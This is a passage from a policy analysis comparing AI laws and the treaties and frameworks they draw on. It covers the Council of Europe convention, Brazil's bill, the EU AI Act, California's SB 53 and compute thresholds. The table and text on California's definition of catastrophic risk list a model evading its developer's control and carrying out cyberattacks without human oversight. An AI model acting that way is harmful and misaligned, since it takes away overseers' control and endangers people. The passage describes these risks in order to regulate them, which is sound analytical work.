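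Digital Watch says enforcement will begin with a grace period of at least a year for guidance and education, followed by fines for persistent non-compliance. It also calls South Korea the first country with formal safety requirements for high-performance AI. That claim holds only if the EU is excluded, because its rules for such models already applied.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

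The Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Eleven non-member countries, including Japan and the United States but not South Korea, took part in the negotiations as observers, as did the EU.

The convention places duties on states, not directly on companies. The full text, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to adopt or maintain measures so that:

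- activities with AI systems are consistent with human rights;
- AI does not undermine democratic institutions, courts or elections;
- AI respects seven principles, including dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy;
- people whose rights an AI system has violated can get a remedy, with enough information to contest a decision and an authority to complain to;
- someone identifies, assesses and mitigates the risks, with tests before first use where appropriate;
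- an independent body oversees compliance.

Each party must also consider whether to ban certain uses, but it need not ban any. The verbs vary in strength from article to article. States "shall" ensure accountability, but they only have to "seek to ensure" that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and they are "called upon" to provide controlled environments for testing. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and states do not have to apply it to national security.

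The phrase "adopt or maintain" means that a state whose existing laws are good enough need not pass a new one. The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report that the measures can include guidance and other "non-legally binding measures".

For private companies, each state chooses between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Suppose that a private employer uses AI to reject job applicants. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces three declarations that show how much the result would vary:

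- Norway will apply the principles to private companies, so its law would have to protect the applicants accordingly.
- Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. According to the explanatory report, these can be voluntary.
- The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, whose high-risk rules will cover the employer's software only from December 2027.

If the employer were a government department, the principles would apply in all three.

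Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the published drafts and found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. The preparatory committee had argued for a framework convention over a detailed one on the grounds that precise duties would be premature, more states would agree to be bound by a framework, and rigid rules might hinder innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker, because states must read them together with existing human rights law. This argument is convincing for public authorities, which human rights law already binds, but less so for companies, since a state can meet its obligation regarding them with a voluntary scheme.

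Japan signed the convention in February 2025, three months before it passed its own Act. If Japan ratifies, its voluntary guidelines could probably count as the "other appropriate measures" the convention allows for companies, though it would still have to show that people have remedies against public bodies. The convention, a binding treaty that draws on voluntary norms, could then take effect for Japanese companies through voluntary guidelines.

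### What the explanatory report says about its sources

The convention's explanatory report is unusually explicit about its sources. It lists texts that the drafters "took into account", including the OECD Recommendation, the Hiroshima principles and code, and the EU AI Act. A second list gives declarations whose elements "inspired" the negotiations, among them the Bletchley Declaration and two G7 leaders' statements.

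Most of these entries show only that the drafters knew the texts. The convention has no list of dangerous capabilities and nothing on model weights or frontier models as a class, so the influence of Hiroshima and Bletchley is hard to find. Its requirement to identify AI-generated content resembles a Hiroshima action, but the AI Act contains a similar rule.

The OECD's influence is clear from both the drafters' acknowledgements and the wording. The drafters credit the OECD for the definition of an AI system and for inspiring a list of activities in the AI lifecycle, from planning and design to retirement. The report also notes that a decision to retire a system "may occur at any point during the operation and monitoring phase", and the same words are in the OECD Recommendation of 2019.

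For the rest of the convention, the AI Act is at least as likely a source as the forums. A law firm's summary on LexBlog describes the Act's influence on the convention as "visible in its drafting", and gives the focus on human-centric AI as an example. But "human-centric" was already in the OECD Recommendation. The AI Act and the Recommendation also both have counterparts to the convention's duty to notify people that they are dealing with AI and to its controlled environments for testing. The public record is unlikely to show where such provisions came from. Stoyanova notes that the plenary documents do not reveal individual states' positions and that the smaller drafting sessions were confidential.

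### Signatures and ratifications

The convention was not in force in late 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Overheid.nl showed no other ratification by late October. The convention therefore needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states.

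The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatories, the EU and 20 countries. Fifteen of the countries are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the 20 belongs to the EU, presumably because the EU acts for its members. That leaves the three necessary ratifications to countries such as Norway and Switzerland.

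The convention will enter into force more than three months after the fifth ratification. If the remaining four ratifications arrived on 15 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May. South Korea did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force.

Enforcement will rely mainly on publicity. Each party must report on its measures within two years, and a conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations. States settle disputes by negotiation. According to the summary on LexBlog, the possibility that anyone will enforce the treaty against a state that fails to act is remote.

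### Brazil's two definitions

Brazil adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI, though it is not an OECD member. Its main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, has had two definitions of an AI system, each resembling a different foreign text.

The first came from a commission of jurists, which finished its draft in December 2022. The draft defines an AI system as one designed to infer how to achieve a given set of objectives, using machine learning or logic and knowledge representation, with input from machines or people. The position that the Council of the EU adopted that month contains all of these elements, including the unusual phrase "infer how to". The jurists can't have relied on the finished position, but earlier Council drafts with much of this wording were circulating. The OECD did not adopt "infers how to" until almost a year later, so its Recommendation cannot have been the source.

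The version that the Brazilian Senate passed on 10 December 2024 drops the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as one that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers how to generate outputs, including content. This is the OECD's 2023 definition with small changes. For example, the OECD had replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, but the Brazilian text refers to a "virtual, physical or real" environment. The drafters apparently added the new word without deleting the old one.

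This is strong evidence of borrowing, though the wording could have reached Brazil through the EU AI Act, which shares the OECD's phrases. The bill's structure suggests a European source, since it bans some uses as an "excessive" risk and regulates others as "high" risk, and the OECD Recommendation has neither category.

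## Same words, different scope

The EU and the American states regulate roughly the same group of companies, and their laws share many terms, including "loss of control" and "cyberattack". After comparing nine frameworks, CSIS summed up the result as "convergence on the how, divergence on the what". The laws require developers to do similar things, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but they differ on which models and dangers they cover and how much harm is enough to count.

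### Systemic and catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act requires a systemic risk to have a "significant impact" on the EU market, but puts no number on it. California's SB 53 is much more specific. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

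- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

METR lists the same risks for New York and Illinois. Some summaries, including Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, mention only deaths, but California's statute also counts serious injuries. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

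| | EU: systemic risk | California: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | "Significant impact", with no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Number of incidents | No limit | One |
| Weapons | A model makes CBRN attacks much easier or more damaging | A model gives "expert-level assistance" |
| Cyberattacks | A model enables large, sophisticated attacks | A model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
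| Loss of control | A risk in its own right | Only if it could cause the amount of harm above |
| Manipulation of the public | Yes | No |
| Fundamental rights | Possibly, if the company finds the risk systemic | No |
| Express exclusions | None in the definition | Information already available elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

The EU's Code of Practice and California's law differ on cyberattacks. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find flaws in hospital software and write the attack code, and 60 patients die when the hospitals' systems fail. Under the Code, this is cyber offence, because the model enabled a large attack. It probably falls outside California's definition, because people directed the attack. If the gang had only chosen the target and left the rest to the model, whether California's definition applied would depend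 on what a court considers "meaningful" oversight.

A model that helped someone mislead voters across Europe could pose a systemic risk, but California's list has no item for manipulation. The closest item is theft by false pretence, which could cover a model that, acting on its own, defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident.

Overall, CSIS is right that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law, but California's law reaches further over models that have not been released. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started to train a frontier model, and large developers must regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using such models internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the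 market, so a model that never leaves the company may escape the EU rules.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

Both laws use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to pick out the most capable models. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would take about a year to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

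The first government text with the higher number was Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security and test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

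The EU nearly adopted the same threshold. On 28 November 2023, four weeks after the American order, the Spanish presidency of the Council sent member states a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), which presumed that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities. Kutterer (2024) reports in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25 in December.

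The lower threshold is a little surprising because, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*, Germany and France had opposed regulating these models at all, fearing it would put their own companies at a disadvantage. But very few models exceeded the threshold at the time. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) thought that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others did, and criticised it as too high.

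CSIS says the American order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, and the November draft supports this. But the order and the draft could both have drawn on the same earlier source. Kutterer quotes a prominent research paper from July 2023 that already suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold.

The evidence for the state laws is stronger. California's definition of a frontier model shares 16 consecutive words with the order, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU text mentions only floating-point operations. The wording may have reached SB 53 through the vetoed SB 1047, which had the same threshold. California did not keep the order's lower threshold for biological models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates the order's rescission to 20 January 2025, eight months before California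 enacted SB 53.

California's definition requires a frontier model to be a foundation model adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks", a phrase that also appears in the Council's November 2023 draft. The final AI Act uses "distinct" instead of the slightly odd "distinctive", so California's wording probably comes from an EU draft or from a source they share.

The computation threshold is the most exact device these laws share, and South Korea also adopted it, at 10^26 operations. It did not come from the forums. The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul concerned the severity of a model's risks, not the amount of computation used to train it. The computation threshold therefore came from American or academic sources.

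### How each law uses its number

In the EU, the 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a presumption that developers can contest. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, lists criteria that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

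In California the number is part of the definition, so no official can extend the law to a smaller model, however dangerous. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The California State Assembly records that the legislature replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. White & Case's *California enacts landmark AI transparency law* says the department has authority to update the definitions, but the statute only lets it recommend changes to the legislature.

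The two laws also count computation slightly differently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes (2025)* points out that the American order did not specify whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counted towards its threshold. California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts fine-tuning, and a recital adds the computation used to generate synthetic training data. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate the data, the EU total would be 1.1 × 10^26, while the California total might be only 9 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold.

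It is hard to know how many models pass either threshold, partly because regulators depend on the companies' own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* notes. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that California's full duties would reach only xAI and OpenAI. METR also names Google and Anthropic among the developers the law governs. Brookings wrongly believed that no model had reached 10^26.

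Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it costs little to measure, and it generally rises with a model's capabilities. They don't think it should decide which safeguards a model needs, because it is a crude measure of risk. More efficient training methods also weaken the link between compute and capabilities over time, so a model below the threshold can come to match an older one above it, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the same progress brings smaller companies above the threshold, and experience may show that models of a given size are fairly safe. Both are reasons to raise it.

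California uses a second test, based on revenue, to exempt smaller companies from its heaviest duties. Those duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, one that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year together with its affiliates. The legislature raised this threshold from $100 million in response to objections to the bill. Brookings reports a concern that companies will stay just below the compute or revenue threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute generally produces a weaker model. That argument doesn't apply to revenue, although counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by splitting itself up.

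### Two models under two laws

Suppose an established company has trained a chatbot model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and earned $2 billion last year. A start-up has trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earned $100 million. Neither has affiliates or other large models, and both offer their models in the EU and California.

In the EU, a company's revenue does not affect which rules apply. The established company's model is at five times the training-compute threshold and the start-up's is at twenty times, so the law presumes that both pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties for all general-purpose models and the additional duties for those with systemic risk. Both companies must meet all of these duties, unless one persuades the Commission that its model is an exception.

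In California, the established company has no duties under SB 53 because its model is at half the threshold. The start-up is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to make it a large frontier developer, so it does not need a safety framework. It must still publish basic facts about its model on release, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections.

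| Duty | Either company in the EU | Established company in California | Start-up in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and a copyright policy | Yes | No | No |
| Notify the authority that the model exists | Yes | No | No |
| Assess and mitigate severe risks | Yes | No | No |
| Protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Yes | No | No |
| Publish information about the model | Summary of training content | No | Release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts |
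| Report serious incidents | Yes | No | Yes, under California's narrower definition |

According to METR, California's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to enforce the start-up's duty to report incidents.

The start-up escapes the framework duty although its model used four times as much computation as the established company's. Its low revenue doesn't prove that it is short of money. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. At those prices, the start-up's run, which was twenty times as large, would have cost hundreds of millions, which it could only have raised from investors. A company with that much funding could afford to write a safety framework. The revenue test exempts small companies, as the legislature intended, but it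 also exempts rich ones that have few customers so far.

### The criticism of "systemic risk"

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticizes the EU's term "systemic risk", arguing that it stands in for uncertainty about what AI models might do rather than identifying a measurable danger. In finance, the term has a fairly settled meaning: one institution's failure spreading through the whole system. The AI Act stretches it to cover effects on democracy, rights and society, which are much harder to trace.

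The definitions are also circular. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition doesn't list these capabilities, so a developer has to look at what the leading models can do to find out what the risk is. Kutterer called the definitions "tautologically structured" in January 2024 and expected them to encourage companies to challenge their classification. The compute threshold gives a developer a separate way to tell whether its model is covered, but it doesn't identify which dangers to look for.

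Carey's second objection is that the Act leaves the missing content to a code of practice that developers help to write, and then to each developer's own assessment. Carey expects companies to favour risks they can measure with technical tests, and cites the draft Code's treatment of fundamental rights.

This objection is only partly right about the final Code, because signatories can't dismiss its four named risks. The objection is convincing on discrimination and privacy, where signatories have much more freedom.

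Carey's third objection, which CDT also raised, is that a product can contain a very powerful model without being high-risk itself. Carey still considers regulation essential, but accepts that more duties for companies that build such products could overburden small companies.

The case for open terms is that lawmakers can't list the dangers of models that don't exist yet. The European Commission expects the set of models with systemic risk to change as the technology advances and society adapts to it, and calls 10^25 FLOP an initial threshold. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The California legislature then passed SB 53, which also largely leaves out smaller models, and admitted in its findings that it might need another law for smaller developers.

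Other attempts to close the gap show how quickly precise rules can become outdated. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap but capable model, in January 2025, New York's legislators added a rule for distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones. CSIS notes that developers could have avoided the rule by producing small, powerful models with another technique. The final act does not include the rule. The Michigan bill bases its thresholds on spending instead of computation. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the past year.

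Carey uses an example from fishing to show how law can depend on unsettled science. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, and experts later questioned whether catching the larger fish was any better for the stock. The example also supports the open approach, because it gives a good reason not to write the science into a statute.

California's figures give companies less certainty than they seem to, because nobody can tell before a release whether a cyberattack by the model would cause $900 million or $1.1 billion in damage. The figures are more useful after an incident, when someone can count the casualties and the costs. Until then, a developer has to interpret words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "expert-level", which are about as vague as the EU's terms.

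The EU's open-ended approach is easier to defend for deciding which models to regulate than for deciding which risks count as systemic. The Commission can designate a dangerous small model without waiting for new legislation, and the developer can contest the decision. But the definition of systemic risk is little help to a developer that has to decide whether discrimination qualifies. More detail in the Code would help without writing a fixed list of risks into the Act.

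### What shared words are worth to a company

Shared vocabulary saves companies that must comply in several places some work on testing, but little on legal analysis. White & Case thinks companies with programmes aligned to the EU's AI Act may have a head start in California, though the detailed duties differ. This is most plausible for weapons risks, because a developer can test once whether a model helps people make a pathogen and use the results under both laws.

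A company that prepared only for California would have a smaller head start in the EU. It would have no analysis of manipulation and might have overlooked attacks directed by people. It might not realise that it has duties in the EU for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Familiar terms make these mistakes more likely, because a lawyer who knows California's definition of loss of control has little reason to suspect that the EU's is wider.

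Complying with one law does not count as complying with the other. The California statute's exception covers only incident reports under designated federal rules, although Brookings suggests that the state will accept standards such as those in the EU AI Act in place of its own filings. A large developer that satisfies the EU's Code must still publish its full framework in California, with any redactions, and report on its internal use of frontier models.

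Shared wording is far more useful among the three American states, because New York and Illinois adopted California's numbers along with its terms. A company that knows whether it is a large frontier developer in California also knows the answer for the other two states. It can then concentrate on the differences in deadlines, audits and filings.

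## How the wording travels, and rival explanations

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) argues that researchers need evidence of a link between the adopters to show how a policy spread from one government to another. That evidence can be a shared template, technical help, a common professional network or the drafters' own account of their decisions. Such evidence exists for at least five channels between the forums and AI law.

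### Legal instructions, officials and secretariats

Some laws require the drafters of codes and guidelines to consider international work. Article 56(1) of the EU AI Act tells the AI Office to take international approaches into account in codes of practice, and Japan's AI Promotion Act requires guidelines in line with international norms. These requirements make drafters consult forum texts but don't determine whose wording they use. The Japanese guideline, for instance, kept a list of principles from earlier Japanese documents.

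Governments also send officials to several negotiations at once. A European Commission official co-chaired the OECD group on AI incidents, whose definition of a serious incident follows the draft AI Act. According to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025), the EU also took part in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention and arguably tried to influence the other participants.

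This kind of influence can be hard to see in the final text because it consists partly of what the drafters left out. South Korea chaired both the expert group that prepared the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and the committee that revised the draft. A government representative at the OECD told Natorski that the chairman steered the debates towards a text the United States could accept. Natorski also reports that the United States limited the public record of the Council of Europe talks by asking states to hold the most sensitive negotiations behind closed doors, because it did not want the states' positions disclosed.

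The third channel is a permanent secretariat. The G7 presidency changes every year and each AI summit has a new host, but the OECD has permanent staff, so other forums tend to hand their work to it. The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the EU launched in 2020, grew to 29 members but struggled with an uncertain budget, an unclear mandate and the dominance of France and Canada. In 2024 it tied itself more closely to the OECD, which was also preparing to run the G7's Hiroshima reports. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recommends that the EU's AI Office share lessons from its Code of Practice with the OECD, which would bring experience with EU law back to a forum.

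### Experts and companies

Some researchers have been involved in AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after Governor Newsom vetoed it, became chair of the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's group on transparency and copyright and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after the veto.

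These overlaps made it easy for ideas to move between Brussels and California, but the same experts got different results in each place. Bengio wanted outsiders to check developers' work. The EU Code requires external evaluation, with exceptions, but California doesn't. The report Bommasani co-wrote proposed third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, but SB 53 made only the whistleblower protection compulsory.

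Companies that operate in several places have reason to want one set of rules. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). Lehane argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. The state gave OpenAI very little of what it asked for, since SB 53 accepts a substitute for its own requirements only for incident reports.

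By the following summer OpenAI preferred an American template. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) promoted "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. The laws would share safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, citing Politico, describes a lobbying effort that moved from California and New York to Illinois.

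Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the laws of the three states look intentionally coordinated. OpenAI could have coordinated them, but so could state lawmakers, since CSIS reports that key ones worked together. OpenAI's lobbying probably explains the spread of the Californian text better than its origin, because in August 2025 the company was asking for a way to avoid a separate state regime rather than offering California a model for one.

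### Why words spread further than duties

Researchers use the term *soft law* for codes, standards and principles without legal force, and *hard law* for statutes and regulations. A government can copy a term into a strategy document with almost no difficulty, but if it copies the term into a statute, the companies it would bind have a reason to object.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reports. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six were in binding law.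 Definitions of general-purpose AI were mostly in guidance and strategies, where precision matters least, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define it.

A text can have more practical force than its legal label suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Even so, the survey suggests that shared vocabulary is poor evidence of shared obligations.

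Das and Guha's study of government AI registers (public lists of the AI systems that agencies use) helps show how documents resemble each other when there is no dominant template. They checked each register for 23 fields, such as a system's purpose or legal basis, and scored the similarity of every pair by dividing the number of fields found in both by the number found in at least one. Registers created around the same time were not significantly more alike than others, and there was no clear regional pattern. Most registers shared basic descriptive fields, but few had fields for appeals, risks or external evaluation.

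Texts drafted separately should look roughly like this, matching on the obvious items and differing on the rest. The three American frontier laws, however, also match on the details, including the numbers.

### Five explanations and what they predict

There are at least five accounts of why the forum texts and the laws agree. Each predicts something different about dates, wording and content.

| Explanation | Order in time | Wording | Content |
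|---|---|---|---|
| Forums shape law | The forum text comes before the final law | The law repeats phrases, and even mistakes, that first appeared in the forum text | The law covers the subjects the forum chose |
| Brussels effect | The EU text comes first | Other countries use the EU's terms and categories | Rules elsewhere become about as strict as the EU's |
| American executive policy | A White House text comes first | American phrases appear in forum texts and foreign laws | Emphasis on national security and the largest models |
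| Company practice | Company policies come first | Laws use the companies' terms | Laws contain few duties that leading developers reject |
| Coevolution | Drafts overlap, with no consistent leader | Texts mix phrases from several sources | Similar procedures, but differences in scope |

The *Brussels effect* is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. It has two forms. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because a single global product is cheaper, and other governments may copy the rules into their own laws. In Almada's summary of the theory, the effect occurs when the EU has a large market, the capacity to regulate it and particularly strict rules. Demand for the product must also not fall much under regulation, and making a separate version for Europe must be impractical for companies.

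The last condition is the most disputed for AI. Schwab and colleagues cite the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving full documentation to European customers and less to the rest. They also cite the reply that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so it is cheaper to follow them worldwide. The reply is stronger for security and testing than for transparency, because a company can't protect a model's weights only in Europe but can easily publish more in one place than in another.

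Companies' global documents show little sign so far of the EU's AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers still used terms from the EU's data protection law, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act. This is only weak evidence against the Brussels effect, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models had only just begun to apply and a privacy policy is an unlikely place to discuss them.

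Few governments have copied the Act either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main exception, with two AI laws that echo the EU's, and finds similar frameworks in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. The Canadian bill has since lapsed. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's bill followed the EU Act closely, and that academics, companies and civil society all opposed it at the hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Other countries have taken up the EU Act's class of high-risk systems, but no other jurisdiction in the survey has adopted its category of general-purpose AI models by name.

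CSIS's own explanation is that the frameworks coevolved between the autumn of 2023 and 2025, as the same companies, academics and civil society groups, some with the same philanthropic funders, took part in each process. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reaches a similar view from an older theory, *experimentalist governance*, which holds that regulators who are unsure what works watch one another, copy selectively and keep their own priorities. On that theory, the EU should borrow about as much from others as they borrow from it.

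The overlap of people is well documented, but coevolution is the hardest of the five explanations to disprove, because almost any order of events fits if nobody consistently leads and texts mix their sources. CSIS also weakens its own case by naming Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, as the first internationally influential document on frontier AI. The White House commitments, which supplied most of the list of dangerous capabilities, came out three months earlier.

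### The definition and the capability list

The forum explanation fits the definition of an AI system fairly well. The final AI Act repeats much of the OECD's revised text, and Recital 12 refers to the work of international organisations. But the OECD revised that text partly to align it with EU rule-making, so it did not simply supply words to legislators. Crum and CSIS would expect this mutual adjustment, with the wording settled at the OECD.

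American executive policy and company practice explain almost nothing here. None of the evidence points to either as the source of the revised wording.

The capability list has a much clearer history. It passed from the White House commitments to the G7's Hiroshima code, then to Recital 110 of the AI Act and, in part, to the EU's Code of Practice. The recital repeats mistakes in the G7 text, which shows that the EU copied from the G7. Because the EU came last, the Brussels effect doesn't explain the list at all. Coevolution is also a poor explanation, because the wording moved in one direction through three steps, even though many of the same governments and companies were involved throughout.

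The list therefore began in American policy and reached Europe through the G7. The original was a set of promises by seven developers, which the government published. It is unclear whether the White House or the companies wrote it, because the published text doesn't show who proposed which item. The testimony that CSIS collected in 2024 from members of the European Parliament concerns only the last step into EU law.

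### The safety framework and the compute threshold

Company practice best explains the safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks before the Seoul commitments and before any law required one. The state laws also fit the prediction about content, since California and New York dropped the audits that industry opposed. Illinois kept its audit, but OpenAI endorsed that bill.

The EU fits this explanation less well, because its regulators started from what companies were doing and then asked for more. Its Code kept external evaluation despite industry's objections. Meta's global affairs chief called the Code an "over-reach", and the company had not signed it by early August 2025.

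Some observers have seen the EU's influence in the frameworks. The Next Web's *New global AI safety commitments echo EU’s risk-based approach* (2024) quoted a policy manager at an AI governance start-up who thought the Seoul companies were taking lessons from the AI Act, but who noted a large difference in that the companies set their own thresholds. The timing also counts against EU influence, since Anthropic's policy came out three months before the political deal on the Act, and the phrase "risk-based" is too common to outweigh that.

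Dunne makes a more careful comparison between the EU Act and the Great American AI Act, the federal draft that built on the state laws. Both define a product and a responsible company, and both require a check before sale and reports of serious incidents. Dunne attributes these similarities to a common source, since both follow the ordinary pattern of product-safety law. The comparison is also mostly with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and Dunne accepts that general-purpose AI does not fit the pattern.

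The compute threshold comes from American executive policy more clearly than anything else in these laws. Three state laws and South Korea's rules use the figure in Executive Order 14110, and no forum text contained a threshold they could have copied. A research paper had suggested the same figure earlier, but governments started using it only after the order. California adopted it after President Trump had revoked the order, so its use no longer depended on the order being in force.

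American influence has since taken another form. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* examines whether deregulation in the United States was encouraging Europeans to pause or rethink the AI Act. If so, Washington was affecting how soon and how strictly the EU regulates, which would not show in the vocabulary.

### Who supplies the words

Critics object that a few rich countries and companies wrote the vocabulary that everyone else is now expected to use. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) warns that frameworks such as the OECD principles and the EU Act are spreading without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that this could widen inequalities. CSIS likewise calls the Global South "conspicuously absent" from the making of the frontier rules.

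The Council of Europe's convention is meant to be open to the world, but the non-member states that negotiated it came from only a few regions. Of the eleven, according to Schwab and colleagues, five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

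Defenders can point out that the forums have opened up to more countries. Brazil and Argentina adhere to the OECD Recommendation, and the Hiroshima Friends Group includes Kenya, Nigeria, India and Laos. Countries also remain free to write their laws differently. In their survey, Schwab and colleagues count the bills before the Kenyan and Nigerian legislatures among the most demanding for companies that provide AI.

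This answers only part of the objection. A country that joins the Friends Group accepts a code that seven governments and the EU had already finished, and had no say in which dangers the code lists. The freedom to word its rules differently is also worth less to a small country, because a large developer may ignore those rules if they don't match the rules of bigger markets.

The evidence for the complaint about companies is more mixed. Chatham House reports that some civil society groups accused the Code's organisers of giving American technology companies privileged access, while others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow. Natorski's finding that states keep the final say is a reasonable reply to the complaint as it applies to the forums. Companies also know things about their models that regulators need to know.

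A company can influence a text without having the final say if it supplies the first draft or the usual terms. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Buzz* gives the example of "emergent capabilities", a phrase that suggests models develop abilities unexpectedly, although some scientists think the effect depends on how testers measure performance. The capability list began as a set of company promises. It included discrimination, which is no longer among the risks that every signatory of the EU Code must treat as systemic. The published drafts don't prove that companies caused that change, but they show that the dangers developers had already written policies about kept their place more easily than the others.

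### Whether early agreement fixes poor categories

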